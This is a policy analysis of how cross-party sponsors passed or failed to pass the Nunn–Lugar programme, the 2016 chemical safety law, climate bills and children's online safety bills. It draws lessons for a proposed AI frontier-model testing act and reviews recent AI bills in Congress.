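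The domestic benefits made it easier to fund the Russian work without drawing on the original programme's annual budget. The bill also gave Nunn a successor in Domenici, who had a local interest because his state, New Mexico, is home to Los Alamos and Sandia, two of the nuclear laboratories whose experts were helping to secure Russian sites. After Nunn retired, the programme's two leading senators, Lugar and Domenici, were both Republicans, which helped while their party controlled Congress.

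By the end of 1996 Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had no nuclear weapons left. That year the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that the programme had done relatively little and hadn't fulfilled its central purpose of destroying nuclear weapons. This was a fair criticism of the slow start, but the programme went on to destroy more weapons. Lugar's count up to December 2009, quoted by Soskis, includes 768 intercontinental missiles, 651 submarine-launched missiles, 155 bombers and 32 nuclear submarines.

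Lugar's figure of 7,514 warheads "dismantled or eliminated" should be treated with more caution. For at least the first five years, Russia refused to let Americans take part in dismantling warheads or even watch. The programme paid instead to destroy missiles and to move and store weapons safely. Arms control treaties would have required Russia to destroy many of those missiles anyway, and the Pentagon claimed only that American help let Russia do so sooner.

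Lugar told the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Ask an Expert* (2016) that the programme in Russia expired in about June 2013, five months after he left the Senate. Russia had announced the previous October that it wouldn't renew the agreement on the old terms, so his departure wasn't the cause. Support in Congress couldn't keep the programme going there without Russia's agreement. The work continued elsewhere, and Carter, who had briefed the senators in 1991, was defence secretary when the programme turned 25, according to the Department of War's *Carter*.

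### How far the case applies to AI

The Nunn–Lugar programme paid to reduce a foreign threat and required nothing of American companies, many of which earned money from it. Nunn and Lugar had to overcome voters' dislike of foreign aid but, unlike supporters of the Frontier Testing Act, they faced no industry that stood to lose from their bill. Bush was also much less hostile to their programme than Trump is to binding AI rules.

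The closest comparison is the budget of CAISSI, the government's AI testing body. To fund more testers, Senator Tennant could reasonably copy the breakfast briefings and the use of defence money, and a few companies might welcome the contracts. He should be careful about the first figure he accepts, since the Pentagon was still asking for about $400 million years after the senators had settled on that amount. The duty to submit models for testing would need a different coalition, because its opponents would include some of the richest companies in the country.

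## How did a senator from each party break the deadlock on chemical safety?

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 is a closer parallel to the Frontier Testing Act than Nunn and Lugar's programme is, because it regulates a whole industry and Congress rewrote it in 2016 with support from both parties. Frank Lautenberg, a New Jersey Democrat, had been trying to strengthen the law for eight years when he agreed on a bill with David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican, in May 2013. Congress took another three years to pass it, and Democrats forced many of the changes made during that time.

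### A law that couldn't ban asbestos

The 1976 law let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict dangerous chemicals, but made the power hard to use. Tens of thousands of chemicals already on the market could stay there without a safety review. EPA could order a company to test one only after finding that it might pose an unreasonable risk, which is hard to establish without test results. In the Congressional Record's *TSCA Modernization Act of 2015* (2016), Vitter said that EPA had required testing for only about 200 chemicals. The Frontier Testing Act would avoid this problem by requiring companies to submit every frontier model for testing, whether or not anyone suspected it was dangerous.

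Even good evidence of harm wasn't enough for EPA to ban a substance. In 1989 EPA banned the manufacture and sale of asbestos products, which cause a deadly cancer. This was EPA's first use of the law's main section to ban a dangerous substance, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the rule down in October 1991, holding that a risk was "unreasonable" only if the harm outweighed the cost of preventing it. The law also required EPA to choose the least burdensome restriction that gave adequate protection, so EPA had to rule out milder measures, such as warning labels, to justify a ban. Rothschild (2024) notes that EPA never again tried to ban a chemical under the old law, which many people came to regard as having no practical force.

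### Five bills and a compromise

Lautenberg introduced reform bills in 2005, 2008, 2010, 2011 and April 2013, without winning a Republican cosponsor for any of them. Committee Democrats approved the 2011 bill a year later, but the full Senate never voted on it.

Lautenberg had also been talking to Vitter since 2011. Vitter later said that they had walked away from the talks several times, and that in late April 2013 they locked a few aides in a room to finish the text. National Law Review (2013) reported that Lautenberg reintroduced his own, stricter bill within weeks of that session. Keeping the stricter bill active may have strengthened his bargaining position, but it had no obvious route to 60 votes.

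Vitter was well placed to reassure other Republicans that the bill was safe to back. He was the senior Republican on the Environment and Public Works Committee, which had jurisdiction over the bill, and Mother Jones' *Progess on Chemical Regulation, At Last?* (2013) described him as a booster of industry. Seven more senators from each party joined the two sponsors when they announced the agreement on 22 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Bipartisan Legislation to Reform TSCA Introduced in U.S. Senate* (2013). The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, praised the agreement the same day. That gave Republicans the same reassurance, so it is hard to say how much Vitter's support added.

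The industry had its own reason to want a federal law, since a stronger EPA could give companies one national rule in place of several state ones. Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat who cosponsored the 2013 bill, argued that tough state rules had pushed the companies to negotiate. The 1976 law preempted a state restriction only if EPA had acted on the same chemical, which it rarely did. As a result, the Congressional Research Service found, state chemical rules had generally escaped preemption. Without the industry's interest in a national rule, Lautenberg might have had much less to offer Vitter.

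### Opposition from the sponsor's own party

Lautenberg died on 3 June 2013, eleven days after introducing the bill. Tom Udall, a New Mexico Democrat, took over after deciding at a dinner that Vitter was committed to finishing the work. Udall said he and Vitter had almost always been on opposite sides.

Their main obstacle was now Barbara Boxer, the California Democrat who chaired the committee. She thought the bill was too weak and too hard on states with strict rules of their own. Several state attorneys general also objected to the clauses preempting state rules. Boxer later told the Senate that she had used "every tool in my arsenal to bring it down until it got better". Udall and Vitter planned to publish a revised draft in September 2014, but shelved it after Boxer released her own version of the text, according to JD Supra.

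Environmental groups were divided. The Environmental Defense Fund's *A bipartisan path forward to reform U.S. chemical safety law* (2013) welcomed the bill as a breakthrough. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Toxic Reform Bill Needs to be Improved* (2013) gave both senators credit but called for stronger protections. Boxer worked with a coalition of 450 organisations and said she couldn't have negotiated the improvements without them.

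Republicans won the Senate in November 2014, and James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican who had cosponsored the 2013 bill, replaced Boxer as chair. Boxer could no longer keep the bill off the agenda, but its supporters still needed Democratic votes on the floor. Jeff Merkley of Oregon, Cory Booker of New Jersey and Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island negotiated about a dozen major changes in committee, which approved the bill by 15 votes to 5 in April 2015. Dick Durbin of Illinois and Ed Markey of Massachusetts then became the 59th and 60th cosponsors, and Udall credited them with improving the fees and the implementation dates. Durbin had cosponsored the 2013 bill from the start, but by waiting this time he could ask for more, because the sponsors wanted enough support to be sure of ending a filibuster.

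The House passed a bill in June 2015 and the Senate passed another in December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proposed Amendments to the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2016). Negotiators combined them over the next five months. The House approved the combined bill by 403 votes to 12 in May 2016, the Senate passed it by voice vote on 7 June, and President Obama signed it on 22 June. Congress named it after Lautenberg, whose widow, Bonnie, had lobbied so persistently that senators called her "the 101st Senator".

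### The bargain, clause by clause

| Clause | 1976 law | 2016 law |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | EPA balances risk against cost | EPA judges risk without considering cost |
| Testing | EPA must first find a possible risk | EPA can order tests when a review needs the information |
| New chemicals | Go on sale unless EPA intervenes | Need a decision from EPA first |
| Deadlines for existing chemicals | No systematic review | About three years to evaluate, then two to issue a final rule |
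| Fees | Provide little of the budget | Cover a quarter of costs, initially up to $25 million a year |
| State rules | Rarely preempted in practice | Preempted at set stages, with exceptions |

The new safety standard separates two questions that the asbestos ruling had combined. If a solvent causes cancer in workers, EPA first decides whether the risk is unreasonable, without considering the price of a substitute. It considers costs only when choosing how to regulate the solvent, and its rule must remove the unreasonable risk. Congress also deleted the "least burdensome" requirement.

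Companies got more predictable national rules in return for fees, tests and tighter limits on trade secrets. They can also ask EPA to evaluate a chemical, which can help them because a finding that a use is safe overrides state restrictions on that use.

Suppose California wants to ban a solvent. It is free to do so until EPA begins considering the solvent for evaluation. From then, it has up to 18 months to impose a ban that will stay in force while EPA studies the chemical. Once EPA publishes the scope of its study, California can't impose a new ban until EPA finishes or misses its deadline. Any final federal rule then replaces the state's restrictions on the uses it covers, unless EPA grants a waiver. State restrictions in place before 22 April 2016 remain in force, and the pause on new bans didn't apply to the first ten chemicals EPA evaluated.

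Boxer listed most of these exceptions among the improvements she had won, along with EPA's new power to order tests and the priority given to asbestos and to chemicals stored near drinking water. But for some items, including the safety standard, she compared the final law with the 1976 one, so her list doesn't show how much the 2013 bill improved. Environmental Defense Fund's *14 major improvements* (2015), a more direct comparison, found 13 areas in which the April 2015 bill was better overall than both the 2013 bill and the 1976 law, but also found that some parts had become more preemptive.

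Boxer didn't get what she wanted, which was for federal rules to be a minimum that states could exceed. Gillibrand voted against the final bill for this reason, though she had cosponsored the first version. *An abbreviated guide*, by Toxic-Free Future, a group that campaigns for stricter rules, concludes that the law took too much power from the states but left them enough to act on many, if not most, chemicals. The states gave up part of their authority in exchange for federal protection, so whether the exchange was worthwhile depended heavily on EPA providing that protection.

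### Ten years of missed deadlines

EPA soon fell behind schedule. *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that EPA defined the scope of its first ten evaluations on time but missed all but one of the later deadlines. From 2017 to 2022, EPA typically completed fewer than 10 per cent of its new-chemical reviews on time. GAO attributed the delays partly to difficulty recruiting and training staff. The delays occurred under both Trump and Biden, so one party's hostility can't fully explain them.

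By June 2026, 571 submissions on new chemicals were waiting for a decision and EPA owed proposed rules on 14 existing chemicals, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). Asbestos was still one of the 14. EPA issued a rule in 2024 against chrysotile, the form companies still imported, and the industry challenged it in the Fifth Circuit. The next rule, on asbestos left in older buildings and products, was due in December 2025, but EPA now promises a proposal by June 2027.

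Companies are unhappy too. At a House hearing, a fragrance and nutrition company's regulatory director said EPA received 593 notices of new chemicals in 2015 but only 154 in 2025 (Mondaq, *House Subcommittee Holds Hearing On Legislation To Modernize TSCA*, 2026). He blamed the review process for driving innovation abroad. The chemistry council's witness said over 80 per cent of current reviews had exceeded the 90-day limit. A slow review now keeps a chemical off the market, whereas under the 1976 law the chemical could go on sale. Tracey Woodruff, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, replied that EPA had approved the overwhelming majority of new chemicals since 2016.

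The law has still produced more than the one it replaced. EPA must complete ten evaluations by 31 December 2026 under a court-approved settlement of a lawsuit over its delays. It had published drafts of two in April, and National Law Review's *No Summer Slowdown* describes seven more released from June onwards, all of which found unreasonable risks. So nine of the ten had reached at least the draft stage, under an administration that generally favours less regulation. The deadlines mattered because people outside government could enforce them in court.

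The rules that follow an evaluation are more vulnerable, and EPA can lose in court for regulating too much or too little. On 15 September 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down an EPA rule that banned 40 uses of the solvent methylene chloride and restricted 13 others. National Law Review's *What's Next for the Future of TSCA* (2026) reports that the court found EPA had exceeded its authority and lacked sufficient evidence. In May another appeals court sent back a rule on a flame retardant because EPA hadn't justified leaving several sources of exposure unregulated.

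### Did support from both parties protect the law?

Congress has left the core of the 2016 law in place, but Republicans have tried to change it. In January 2026 they circulated a House draft that would limit new-chemical reviews to the uses a company identifies, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *House Releases Discussion Draft Of Legislation To Modernize TSCA* (2026). In February, Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican who had supported the 2016 clause on drinking water, released a Senate draft. Marrapese notes in *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026) that Capito's draft made no significant changes to the process for evaluating existing chemicals. That restraint is slight evidence that people who help make a bargain are slower to undo it. But Vitter and Inhofe had both left the Senate by then, and neither draft had Democratic support. Democratic opposition probably did more to stop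 the drafts than any Republican loyalty to the 2016 deal.

Some of the dispute goes back to the original bargain. On the day the Senate passed the law, four Democratic negotiators stated in the Congressional Record that it made "significant changes" to how EPA reviewed new chemicals. Vitter said in the same record that leaving the process materially unaltered had been critical to the compromise. Dimitri Karakitsos, who had negotiated for the Republicans, repeated Vitter's interpretation to the House in January 2026. Michal Freedhoff, who now works for the same law firm as Karakitsos, had negotiated for Markey and then run EPA's chemicals office under Biden. She told the Senate in March that parts of its draft could stop EPA from getting the data it needed.

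Vitter also said that EPA would have to judge each use of a chemical separately. The Fifth Circuit took that view in September, and EPA sent the White House a final rule on 4 November that would adopt it for future evaluations, according to Legal 500's *EPA Sends Revised TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures Rule To OMB For Review* (2026). The change could widen preemption, because EPA would clear some uses of a chemical even if it found others dangerous, and states could then no longer restrict the cleared uses. Ambiguous wording may have helped both parties agree in 2016, but it left courts and later officials to decide what the law required.

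Support from both parties did much less to protect EPA's capacity. Boxer had warned in 2016 that the law would "only be as good as the EPA is good". The administration's 2027 budget request would cut about 61 full-time posts from the chemicals programme. Freedhoff said in March that about a quarter of all EPA staff had left in the past year, according to National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026). The fees were supposed to provide steadier funding, but Congress authorised them for only ten years. A stopgap law extended them from 30 September to 11 December, according to Bergeson's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). Aidala thinks Congress may renew them before the new members arrive (*The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, 2026).

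EPA's delays also reduce its income. Manufacturers of five chemicals must pay the first half of their evaluation fees, $2,143,500 per chemical, within 180 days of EPA publishing the final scope of its study. EPA had not published any of the five scopes by late June, so about $10.7 million can't come due before its authority to collect fees expires.

Marlowe and Tennant would face the same problem with the Frontier Testing Act. The bill requires companies to submit a model before release but doesn't specify what happens if CAISSI has too few testers to examine it promptly. If the company could release the model anyway, a later Congress could make the Act ineffective by cutting CAISSI's budget. If the company had to wait, the same cut would cause long delays, and companies might lobby for more testers or for repeal.

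## Why have some measures with sponsors in both parties failed?

Cross-party sponsors may be less dependable than they look from the weapons and chemicals bills, which both recovered from early setbacks. Senate Republicans and Democrats worked together on climate bills from 2003 to 2010 without getting one past a filibuster. A House climate caucus that admitted Republicans and Democrats in pairs grew to 90 members. Most of its Republicans then voted to condemn a carbon tax. A bill on children's online safety passed the Senate 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House never voted on it.

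### Seven years of climate bills

John McCain, an Arizona Republican, and Joe Lieberman, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Climate Stewardship Act in January 2003. It would have capped greenhouse gas emissions from most of the economy at their 2000 level by 2010. Companies would have traded emission allowances, so those that could cut emissions cheaply could sell their spare allowances to those that couldn't. Congress had used the same method against acid rain in 1990, with support from both parties.

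Republican leaders had little reason to give the bill a vote, so the sponsors forced one. They refused to let the Senate's energy bill go to negotiations with the House until they were promised a debate and a vote on their own bill, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Global Warming*. The Senate rejected their bill 55 to 43 that October. McCain and Lieberman had expected to lose and had said they would count more than 40 votes as a success, AIP's *Senate Votes Against Mandatory Greenhouse Gas Emissions Controls* (2003) reported. Six Republicans, including Richard Lugar, voted for the bill, and ten Democrats voted against it, according to AIP's *Senate Roll Call Vote on Greenhouse Gases Control Amendment* (2003).

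The sponsors tried again in 2005 and added more than $600 million in subsidies for new nuclear power plants. Salon's *While world burns, Democrats say no to nukes* (2005) describes the subsidies as an apparent attempt to win Republican votes. Six Republicans voted in favour, the same number as before, and four Democrats who had voted yes in 2003 voted no. Three of them, including Barbara Boxer, blamed the subsidies. The bill lost 60 to 38. Republicans had gained four Senate seats in 2004, so the subsidies don't explain the whole decline in support, but they seem to have lost the bill votes without attracting any.

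Senators who wanted to act on climate change also had an easier option. The Senate voted 66–29 for an amendment from Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican, that relied on voluntary cuts and offered tax incentives and $2 billion over five years for research. AI companies' voluntary accord with Trump could similarly let senators oppose the Frontier Testing Act and say they support safety without voting for a binding rule.

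| Year | Bill | Votes in favour | Republicans in favour | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | McCain–Lieberman | 43 | 6 | About 6% |
| 2005 | McCain–Lieberman, with nuclear subsidies | 38 | 6 | About 5% |
| 2008 | Lieberman–Warner | 48 | 7 | About 5.5% |
| 2010 | Kerry–Lieberman | No vote | None had committed | About 9.5% |

The best result came in June 2008, when a bill from Lieberman and John Warner, a Virginia Republican, fell 12 votes short of cloture (Snow 2008, *Lieberman-Warner cloture vote falls short; bill pulled*). Democrats won the presidency and a larger Senate majority that November, so supporters of a cap had good reason to think they needed only a few more Republicans.

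### The Republicans who moved away

By then McCain was no longer much help. The League of Conservation Voters scores members of Congress on how often they vote for environmental measures. In *Naming the Problem*, Skocpol (2013) used these scores to show that McCain moved sharply away from environmentalists in 2007, while he was competing for the Republican presidential nomination. From 2007 to 2009 his scores were even lower than those of his party's leaders in Congress. He still spoke in favour of a cap during the 2008 campaign, and environmental groups kept treating him as a likely partner.

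McCain's party had been moving away from Democrats on the environment for much longer. The gap between the average Republican and Democrat in Congress on environmental votes grew from 29 points in 1990 to 63.5 in 2000 and 73.5 in 2010. Most of this change came before McCain's first bill, so the six Republican votes for it were already unusual in 2003.

Republican voters moved later. The gap between Republicans and Democrats on whether climate change was a threat doubled from about 25 points in 2001 to about 50 in 2010, according to Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013). Before public concern fell, the share of Americans who told Gallup they worried a great deal about global warming rose from 26 per cent in 2004 to 41 per cent in March 2007. Skocpol argues that conservative media, especially Fox News, then turned Republican viewers against climate science. She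 also cites a study by Robert Brulle and two colleagues that tracked public concern quarterly from 2002. Concern tended to fall when Republicans in Congress voted and argued against environmental bills, and to rise when Democrats warned about the threat. Severe weather and news about climate science made no significant difference.

The study can't show that politicians caused all of these changes, but it fits Cohen's finding that people change their view of a policy when they learn which party supports it. It is also a reason to be cautious about current polls on AI. After the 2003 defeat, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Casts Historic Vote on McCain-Lieberman Global Warming Bill* (2003) quoted a poll in which 75 per cent of respondents supported making major industries cut their emissions, which is about as high as support for AI safety rules today.

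### The talks of 2010

The House passed a climate bill by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009, with eight Republicans in favour and 44 Democrats against. In the Senate, Lieberman and John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, worked on a separate bill with Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican. Graham had been a sceptic and had voted against the 2003 bill, so by the signalling argument his support should have been more persuasive than McCain's.

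Their draft aimed to cut emissions to 17 per cent below their 2005 level by 2020 and 80 per cent below it by 2050. In return, it would have allowed more offshore oil drilling and subsidised nuclear power. The senators planned to publish it on 26 April 2010, but Graham withdrew two days earlier because Harry Reid, the Democratic majority leader, was considering taking up an immigration bill first. Graham called this "a cynical political ploy" and wrote that it broke commitments made to the three senators, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why Graham balked; can Dems win by losing on climate AND immigration?*.

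Skocpol considers immigration a pretext and thinks Graham was afraid of the Tea Party, a conservative movement that was helping to defeat Republicans in primaries. Those who lost in 2010 included Bob Inglis, a South Carolina congressman who accepted climate science, and Mike Castle of Delaware, who had voted for the House bill. Her explanation is more convincing for McCain, who faced a conservative primary challenger that year, than for Graham, who didn't have to face voters until 2014. Graham's complaint was also plausible, since an immigration bill could have caused trouble for Republicans in the midterm elections, as WBUR (2010) noted.

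Kerry and Lieberman published the bill in May without Graham. The draft's offer of more drilling had become harder for Democrats to accept because a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico had been leaking oil since April. Reid abandoned the bill on 22 July. "As we stand here today we don't have one Republican vote," Kerry said, according to MPR News' *Senate Dems abandon comprehensive energy bill* (2010). A fallback limiting only power companies' emissions had also failed to attract 60 votes.

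In *Anatomy of a Senate Climate Bill Death*, Weiss (2010) argues that no champion could have won that year. He worked for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that had supported the legislation, so he had some reason to blame outside forces, but the ones he names were large. Unemployment had reached 10.1 per cent in October 2009, and by his count Congress had passed no major environmental law since 1970 in any year when unemployment averaged more than 7.7 per cent. Republican leaders had decided to oppose all of President Obama's main bills. Electricity, oil and gas companies spent more than $500 million on lobbying in 18 months, though some of the power companies supported the House bill.

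Skocpol doubts that the recession caused the climate bill to fail, because Congress passed Obama's health care law during the same recession. But Democrats passed the health law without any Republican votes, while the climate bill needed some because it could not count on Democratic senators from coal and oil states. The recession may not have made a climate law impossible, but it probably made those Democrats harder to win over, so the bill needed more Republicans.

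### A caucus that members joined in pairs

Some House members tried to rebuild Republican support gradually. In February 2016, two Florida members, Republican Carlos Curbelo and Democrat Ted Deutch, founded the Climate Solutions Caucus with help from Citizens' Climate Lobby, a volunteer group that wants a carbon tax. A caucus is an informal group of legislators with no power over bills. Unusually, members could join this one only with someone from the other party, so it always had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats.

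The rule kept the caucus from becoming mostly Democratic, but it also gave every Democrat who wanted to join a reason to recruit a Republican, however weak that Republican's interest in climate policy. By the 2018 elections, the caucus had 90 members, including Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican who had introduced a bill to abolish the Environmental Protection Agency.

Critics in the environmental movement said that membership gave Republicans cover, because they could tell worried voters that they were working on climate change while voting against measures to deal with it. The caucus's record supports much of this charge:

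| Vote | Result | What Republican members did |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017, drop a Pentagon study of climate risks | Failed 185–234 | Most voted to keep the study |
| December 2017, tax law that opened an Arctic refuge to drilling | Passed | Most voted for it |
| July 2018, resolution condemning a carbon tax | Passed 229–180 | Most voted for it |

The 2017 tax law is a weak test, since few Republicans would have voted against their party's main tax cut over one clause on drilling. The 2018 resolution is a better test because it dealt only with a carbon tax and had no legal force, so a Republican could oppose it without blocking anything the party needed. Only six House Republicans opposed it, although the caucus had more than 40 Republican members.

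Curbelo and Deutch replied that Republicans needed somewhere to start discussing the subject before anyone could expect difficult votes from them. They pointed to the Pentagon study, which survived because 46 Republicans voted with the Democrats. That vote is reasonable evidence that the caucus could help block a hostile measure. But the study was cheap, and the defence secretary, Jim Mattis, had called climate change a security problem, so some of the 46 would probably have voted to keep it without the caucus.

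Curbelo did more than most members of his caucus. Days after the resolution passed, he introduced a bill to tax carbon at $24 a tonne, but hardly any Republicans cosponsored it and no committee took it up. He lost his seat that November, and about half the caucus's Republicans lost or retired at the same time. Many represented closely divided districts, which gave them a reason to join the caucus but also made them likely to lose in a good year for Democrats. Their departures therefore don't show that voters punished them for caring about the climate.

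After that, Deutch had little Republican support left for a carbon fee. He introduced a bill for one in November 2018 and again in January 2019. The second version drew more than 80 cosponsors, but Francis Rooney of Florida was the only Republican among them, and Rooney soon announced that he would retire.

The caucus's main weakness was that it required nothing of members after they joined. Organisers of an AI safety caucus could require each member to cosponsor a binding bill within a year. Fewer Republicans would join, but advocates would learn which ones would defend a difficult vote.

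### How a bill with 91 votes stopped in the House

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were much more committed than most members of the climate caucus. They introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022 and rewrote it several times to meet objections. Its central clause, a "duty of care", would require online platforms to take reasonable care in designing features to prevent or reduce certain harms to children, including sexual exploitation, eating disorders and suicidal behaviour. If a platform's recommendations kept sending a 13-year-old videos about extreme dieting, regulators could argue that the company had breached this duty.

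Free speech groups objected that platforms would remove lawful material to avoid being sued, such as a forum where people help one another recover from eating disorders. Gay and transgender rights groups feared that conservative officials would use the law against material about sexuality and gender. Blackburn added to that fear in 2023 when she named protecting children from transgender influence as a priority shortly before discussing the bill, though her office denied any connection. The reputation that could reassure conservatives made some Democrats suspicious. In early 2024 the sponsors narrowed the duty and took away state attorneys general's power to enforce it, and several of these groups dropped their opposition.

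The Senate passed the bill in July 2024, together with a children's privacy bill. A House committee approved a weaker version in September, but Speaker Mike Johnson never brought it to the floor. Johnson and other Republican leaders said they supported the bill's aims but worried about censorship. Some conservatives feared that a Democratic administration would use the law against posts opposing abortion. Two groups with opposite politics therefore feared the same clause, and a change that reassured one could alarm the other.

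Microsoft and Snap supported the bill, while Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lobbied against the Senate's version. In December 2024 Meta announced a $10 billion data centre in Louisiana, Johnson's home state, and some campaigners suggested a connection. There is no direct evidence that the announcement influenced Johnson, and House leaders had raised concerns about speech months earlier.

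That same month, Blackburn and Blumenthal published another revision, negotiated with the social media company X. Elon Musk, X's owner and one of Trump's closest allies, endorsed it, as did Donald Trump Jr. Both were well placed to assure House Republicans that the bill wouldn't silence conservatives. Johnson still declined to hold a vote, and the bill lapsed when the Congress ended in January 2025. The bill also had sponsors from both parties in the House, Gus Bilirakis and Kathy Castor of Florida, but neither controlled the schedule.

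### Two bills in 2026

Blackburn and Blumenthal reintroduced the bill in May 2025, but in March 2026 the Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved their own package, the KIDS Act, on a party-line vote. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the committee, then negotiated changes with Frank Pallone of New Jersey, its senior Democrat. Pallone won more privacy protections and the right of states to pass stricter laws, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). But the package had no duty of care and would require platforms only to have "reasonable policies" to deal with a list of harms such as sexual exploitation and drug sales.

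The House passed the package on 29 June by 267 votes to 117 under suspension of the rules, 11 more than it needed. Eighty-five Democrats and 32 Republicans voted against it, according to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*. Blackburn and Blumenthal said they would not support a bill without the duty of care. Civil liberties groups disliked both versions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, for example, warned that the House bill would push platforms to check users' ages with identity documents or face scans, though it didn't explicitly require this.

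The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version of Blackburn and Blumenthal's bill by voice vote on 5 August. On 30 September Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican who had voted no in 2024, objected. Paul argued that the duty would turn companies into content moderators directed by the government.

One objection was enough to block the quick route, but it couldn't have stopped a bill with anything like 91 votes if John Thune, the majority leader, had set aside several days for debate. Lack of floor time was a bigger obstacle for Blackburn and Blumenthal than lack of support. Even if the Senate had passed the bill again, they would still have had to agree with the House on the duty of care.

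Pressure from outside Congress has continued. In August Meta reached a settlement with most states over harm to children, worth up to about $17 billion if the court approves it. On 3 November, 45 state and territorial attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to pass the Senate version of KOSA, arguing that the country needs protections beyond those in the settlement, according to Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*. Tammy Rodriguez, a Connecticut mother who has worked on online safety since her 11-year-old daughter died in 2021, similarly said in Connecticut Public's *After settlement, CT mom pushes Congress to take up online safety* (2026) that a law would cover every company.

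Both bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless the chambers agree on a text first. If they lapse, the dispute could shift to one between Democrats. Maria Cantwell, who is expected to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants the duty of care, while Pallone negotiated the House bill that left it out.

### What could better champions have changed?

Graham's withdrawal probably made very little difference to the 2010 climate bill by that spring. Democrats and their independent allies had 59 seats, so they seemed to need only one Republican. But Weiss estimates that several Democrats would have voted no whatever the sponsors did, so the bill needed at least four or five Republicans. Even if Graham had stayed, it would have been three or four votes short, and no other Republican was seriously negotiating. McCain was more likely to change the outcome, since he might have brought former supporters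 such as Olympia Snowe of Maine with him, but by then he had his own primary to win.

Climate campaigners might have done more before 2009. Skocpol argues that they put too much effort into bargains with company executives and too little into building organisations across the country, which health care campaigners had done. The comparison is useful, but health care campaigners only needed to keep Democrats together, while climate campaigners also had to keep Republican support. It isn't clear that liberal groups in Republican states could have done that.

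The children's safety bill failed over its duty of care, which its sponsors could have dropped. The House showed in June 2026 that it would pass a bill without the duty, but Blackburn and Blumenthal refused to give it up because they thought the law would be too weak. Whether that was a mistake depends on how much the House version would protect children, and on whether a later Congress offers something better. Nobody knows how the full House would vote on the duty itself, because House leaders have never allowed a vote. A majority of members can force one by signing a discharge petition, so a House champion willing to collect 218 signatures might have made more difference than another senator.

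Senator Tennant could run into the same problem with the Frontier Testing Act. If he won 70 votes in the Senate for the power to suspend dangerous models, House leaders could still pass a version that replaced that power with company safety policies. It would help if he and Representative Marlowe agreed in advance on what, if anything, they would accept in its place. They also have reason to seek a vote before AI divides the parties as climate change did. But an early vote would not guarantee passage. McCain and Lieberman got a vote on their climate bill in 2003, when three quarters of the public supported the basic idea, and were 17 votes short of cloture.

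## What have cross-party sponsors achieved on AI in Congress?

Republicans and Democrats have jointly sponsored many AI bills since 2023, but hardly any have become law. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected bills, listed only the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 as enacted as of its 3 August update. That law deals with sexual images published without the subject's consent. Congress has passed no comparable law on frontier models.

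| Measure | Main sponsors | Content | Furthest stage reported by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Makes platforms remove intimate images within 48 hours | Law, May 2025 |
| Amendment deleting a ban on state AI laws | Blackburn (R), Cantwell (D) | Leaves states free to regulate AI | Senate approved it 99–1, July 2025 |
| DEFIANCE Act | Durbin (D), Graham (R) | Lets victims of sexual deepfakes sue | Passed Senate, January 2026 |
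| KIDS Act | Guthrie (R), after a deal with Pallone (D) | Includes disclosures and parental controls for chatbots | Passed House, June 2026 |
| GUARD Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Bans AI companions for minors | Senate committee, April 2026 |
| CHATBOT Act | Cruz (R), Schatz (D) | Gives parents control of children's chatbot accounts | Senate committee, August 2026 |
| Catastrophic risk framework | Romney (R), Reed (D), Moran (R), King (I) | Licenses the most dangerous models | Introduced as a bill, December 2024; lapsed |
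| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Requires federal testing before release | Introduced, September 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley (R), Murphy (D) | Makes companies liable for hacking by AI agents | Announced, October 2026 |

Every unfinished bill in the table lapses on 3 January 2027, including those that have passed one chamber.

### Why the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed

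Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. It makes publishing an intimate image of someone without their consent a federal crime, whether the image is real or made with AI. A platform must remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim.

Cruz could point to a constituent who had needed the Take It Down Act. In October 2023 a classmate in Aledo, Texas, used AI to turn photographs of Elliston Berry, then 14, into fake nudes and shared them on Snapchat. Her family spent about nine months trying to get the images removed, and succeeded only after Cruz's office stepped in. Berry then campaigned for the bill with him. Senators could see whom the bill was meant to help and how its 48-hour deadline for removing images would have helped her.

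The bill also met little resistance from the companies it regulated. Meta, Google and Snap endorsed it, and large platforms already had rules against such images. Free speech groups objected that 48 hours was too short to check whether a request was genuine, so platforms would delete lawful material to be safe. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of image abuse, supported the criminal penalties but expected people to misuse the removal rule. Similar worries about censorship had helped to stop the Kids Online Safety Act in the House, but the House passed this bill 409 to 2, with both no votes coming from Republicans.

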